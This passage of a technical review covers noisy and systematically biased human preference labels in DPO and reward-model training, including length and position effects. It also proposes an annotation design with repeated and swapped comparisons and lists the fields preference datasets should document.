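Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested what happens when content determines which labels are wrong. They used a formula to choose which pairs' labels to reverse, based on features such as answer length. With 10% of labels reversed, a small model trained with robust DPO identified the better answer in 65.9% of test pairs, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO. With 40% reversed, the main problem with robust DPO was that it no longer helped. The small model scored 47.7%, below chance, compared with 51.9% for plain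 DPO, and for two larger models the methods were within about a point of each other.

Xu and colleagues propose an alternative that estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. It scored 70.8% in the test where robust DPO scored 47.7%. The test favoured their method because the simulated flips came from the same kind of formula that the method fits, though the method saw only the length features. The method also can't represent the kind of length effect described earlier. Its features include the size of the length gap but not which answer is longer, so a flip is equally likely in either direction. If two answers are equally good, such flips leave the split at 50% whatever their rate. The model can fit a 73% share for the longer answer only by giving that answer a higher reward.

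Some methods that discard suspicious pairs treat a label as clean if the model being trained already predicts it well. Once that model has learned to favour long answers, the labels it predicts poorly are those where a short answer won, so these methods discard the labels that could have corrected the bias.

Many experiments can't reveal the problems systematic errors cause because researchers create the errors by swapping answers at random, as in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026). Even against random swaps, *CompassDPO* (2026) found that label smoothing and robust DPO only slowed the loss of performance as the swap rate rose to 30%. *DeDPO* (2026) provides evidence on systematic errors, because it trained image generators partly on labels from an AI annotator. Plain DPO beat label smoothing and two other robust methods, which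 the paper attributes to the AI annotator's consistent differences from people.

The benchmarks used in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) check only which answer gets the higher reward, so they may miss some systematic shifts in ratings. This may explain an apparently contrary result. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained reward models on ratings with a systematic shift and found almost no change in their benchmark scores, whereas random labels lowered them. A shift that applies equally to every pair, whatever the answers say, may change the size of the rewards but leave most rankings the same, much like a position effect when answers are shown in random order. A shift toward longer answers, however, would change rankings.

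When the cause is visible in the text, modelling it directly is the better remedy. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) treats length bias as content-dependent noise and builds an auxiliary dataset of pairs where the winner was much longer, to learn the bias separately. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a term for length or formatting to DPO, with a value shared by all annotators plus a deviation for each one. It reports that plain DPO learned the bias in every setting tested and that the added terms removed most of it. Like any length adjustment, these terms may also remove useful content.

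### An evaluator that learned the order of the replies

A trained evaluator can have a position effect even if its training data don't favour either position. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained a small network to predict which of two HH-RLHF replies a person had preferred. The network's input was a language model's internal activity as it processed each reply. An earlier version of the work reported 95.2% accuracy, but the test always put the preferred reply first.

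When Kirin repeated the test on 8,552 pairs, the evaluator was right 94.9% of the time with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. In 75.8% of pairs it chose whichever reply came first in both orders. Let s(c, r) be its score with the chosen reply first and s(r, c) its score with the rejected reply first, where a positive score picks the first reply. Then

content part = ½ × [s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

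order part = ½ × [s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

These correspond to s × d and g in the logit choice model. On average, the order part was 1.5 times as large as the content part. Judged by the content part alone, the evaluator was right 64.7% of the time.

The training procedure swapped the two replies at random, so their order carried no information about which one the annotator had preferred or where it had been on her screen. This makes it less likely that the evaluator's lean came from the annotators' own position effect, or from a training file that always listed the preferred reply first. Kirin didn't test what caused the lean. It may have been an accident of one training run, since it was strongest after the second pass through the data and had vanished by the fourth. A constant lean doesn't help predict preferences when the order is random, so further training would tend to remove it.

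An earlier check found that scores in the two orders moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94, which shows that the evaluator responded to content. The check could not have found the evaluator's lean toward one position, because adding the same constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Developers need to score every pair in both orders and average the results.

If 39% of HH-RLHF labels were wrong, as claimed, and the errors were random flips, no evaluator could predict more than 61% of the labels in the long run. The 64.7% is above that limit, so either the 39% estimate is too high for these test pairs, or some of the supposed errors follow a pattern that an evaluator can learn.

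### A design for 10,000 comparisons

*LLMAdBench* already has several parts of a good design. Ai and colleagues randomised the slots, shuffled the tasks so that the same advertiser never appeared twice in a row, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with terms for ties and for order. Their 18,576 judgments work out to exactly one per pair, question and labelling condition, so the data can't show how often a person would change their answer if the slots were swapped. The eight AI judges they tested changed their verdict in 31% of cases on average when the slots were swapped. Human preferences were nearly the same when the conversations were split into random halves, but this check can't detect a bias that all annotators share, because it would appear in both halves.

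The following design adds repeats. It assumes 50 annotators who each make 200 comparisons, in four sessions of 50. Of the 10,000 comparisons, 9,000 are first showings and 1,000 are repeats. Half of the repeats show the two responses in the same order as before, and half swap them.

| Measurement | Question it answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of picks that go to the first slot | Do annotators lean the same way on average? | 0.5 points |
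| The same share for one annotator | Does she have a steady lean of her own? | 3.5 points |
| Same-order agreement minus swapped agreement | Does order change answers, even if the leans cancel out? | 2.7 points |

The standard error of 0.5 points applies only to these 50 annotators. If annotators' first-slot shares typically differ from the average by 10 points, the standard error for annotators in general is 1.5 points. A project would then gain more by adding annotators than by adding pairs.

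The 2.7-point figure assumes that about 75% of repeats agree. It is precise enough to detect a strong effect that cancels out overall. In the earlier example with good and poor pairs, the annotator's first-slot share was exactly 50%, but the agreement rates for her two kinds of repeats would differ by 11 points. A gap of 2.5 points, like the one in the conjoint surveys, would usually go undetected. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 4,700 repeats of each kind, nearly the whole budget. The overall first-slot share is far more sensitive to a modest effect common to all annotators.

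Assignment should balance slots and timing together. Four annotators judge each of 2,250 pairs. Two see A first and two see B first, and within each order, one judges the pair in the first half of a session and the other in the second half. Every annotator has her own random sequence within these limits, and if the pairs compare two chatbots, each chatbot comes first equally often for her. The first two sessions contain only new pairs. Two more sessions on later days each contain 40 new pairs and 10 repeats, which the software picks at random from the earlier sessions and assigns at random to the same or the swapped order. A change of mind between days lowers agreement on both kinds of repeats, so it should not create a gap between them, but it will look like random noise. Moving some repeats into the original session would help separate changes of mind from random noise, but it would make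 the estimate of the gap less precise.

The log should record the annotator's choice as she made it, "left" or "right", along with her identifier, the two texts and which side each appeared on, the pair's position in the session, and the times when the pair appeared and she answered. It should also record when each break started and ended, the version of the instructions and screen layout, and whether the pair is a repeat. The previous pair and answer can then be worked out from the order of the entries.

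Breaks can help identify fatigue as well as relieve it. If the software randomly gives each annotator a ten-minute break after either pair 20 or pair 30, the analyst can compare annotators who have just rested with others at the same point who haven't. Better consistency among those who have rested suggests fatigue, since a rest should relieve tiredness but would not teach the task.

The order of the analysis matters because a decision at one step can hide an effect that a later step would have found.

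1. Before collecting data, write down the model and the rules for exclusion.
2. Check in the log that the software balanced the slots and the timing as planned.
3. Calculate the first-slot share overall, for each annotator and for each half of the session.
4. Compare agreement on same-order and swapped repeats.
5. Fit the joint model, with a position effect for each annotator and terms for the session and the previous answer. Report results with and without length.
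6. Only then apply the exclusion rules, so that they don't remove annotators for a position effect, and report the results both ways.
7. Train the reward model with the slot term included, set that term to zero when scoring answers, and test the result in both orders.

### What datasets record and what they should document

Outside analysts can follow these steps only if the published data contain the necessary fields. Kaufmann and colleagues could compare response times within each person because MultiPref includes annotator identifiers and response times, and *BA-DPO* used the same dataset to estimate individual deviations in the weight annotators give to length. The labels in *LLMAdBench* are recorded as Version A or Version B, so analysts can see which slot was chosen. HH-RLHF gives only a chosen and a rejected conversation for each pair, without their original slots.

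An analyst can recover some of the information a dataset omits. Length and formatting can be measured if the dataset includes the texts, and breaks can be estimated from gaps between timestamps if these come with annotator identifiers. But nobody can reconstruct from the answers which slot each response appeared in or the order in which the pairs were shown.

Survey methodologists ask data collectors to document the design of the task too. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task that asked whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. All five versions covered the same 3,000 tweets, apparently the ones Beck and colleagues later analysed for order effects. The share of labels for hate speech was 26.8% when both questions appeared on one screen and 33.5% when annotators judged all their tweets for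 hate speech before judging any for offensive language.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on the labels from each version. For offensive language, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% on a common test set. Models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others, so there is little sign that they learned standards specific to their versions. For hate speech, the models' predictions agreed across versions more closely than the annotators' majority labels did. Some of the annotators' disagreement must be due to chance, because each majority came from only three people.

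The evidence is therefore stronger for an effect on the labels than for a large effect on the models trained on them. Kern and colleagues note that the meaning of the effect on the labels depends on whether a tweet has one correct label. If it does, the differences between versions are errors. Otherwise, each version measures a slightly different concept, and users of the data need to know which version produced the labels. For pairwise preferences, that means publishing the screen layout, instructions and rules for assigning slots along with the choices.
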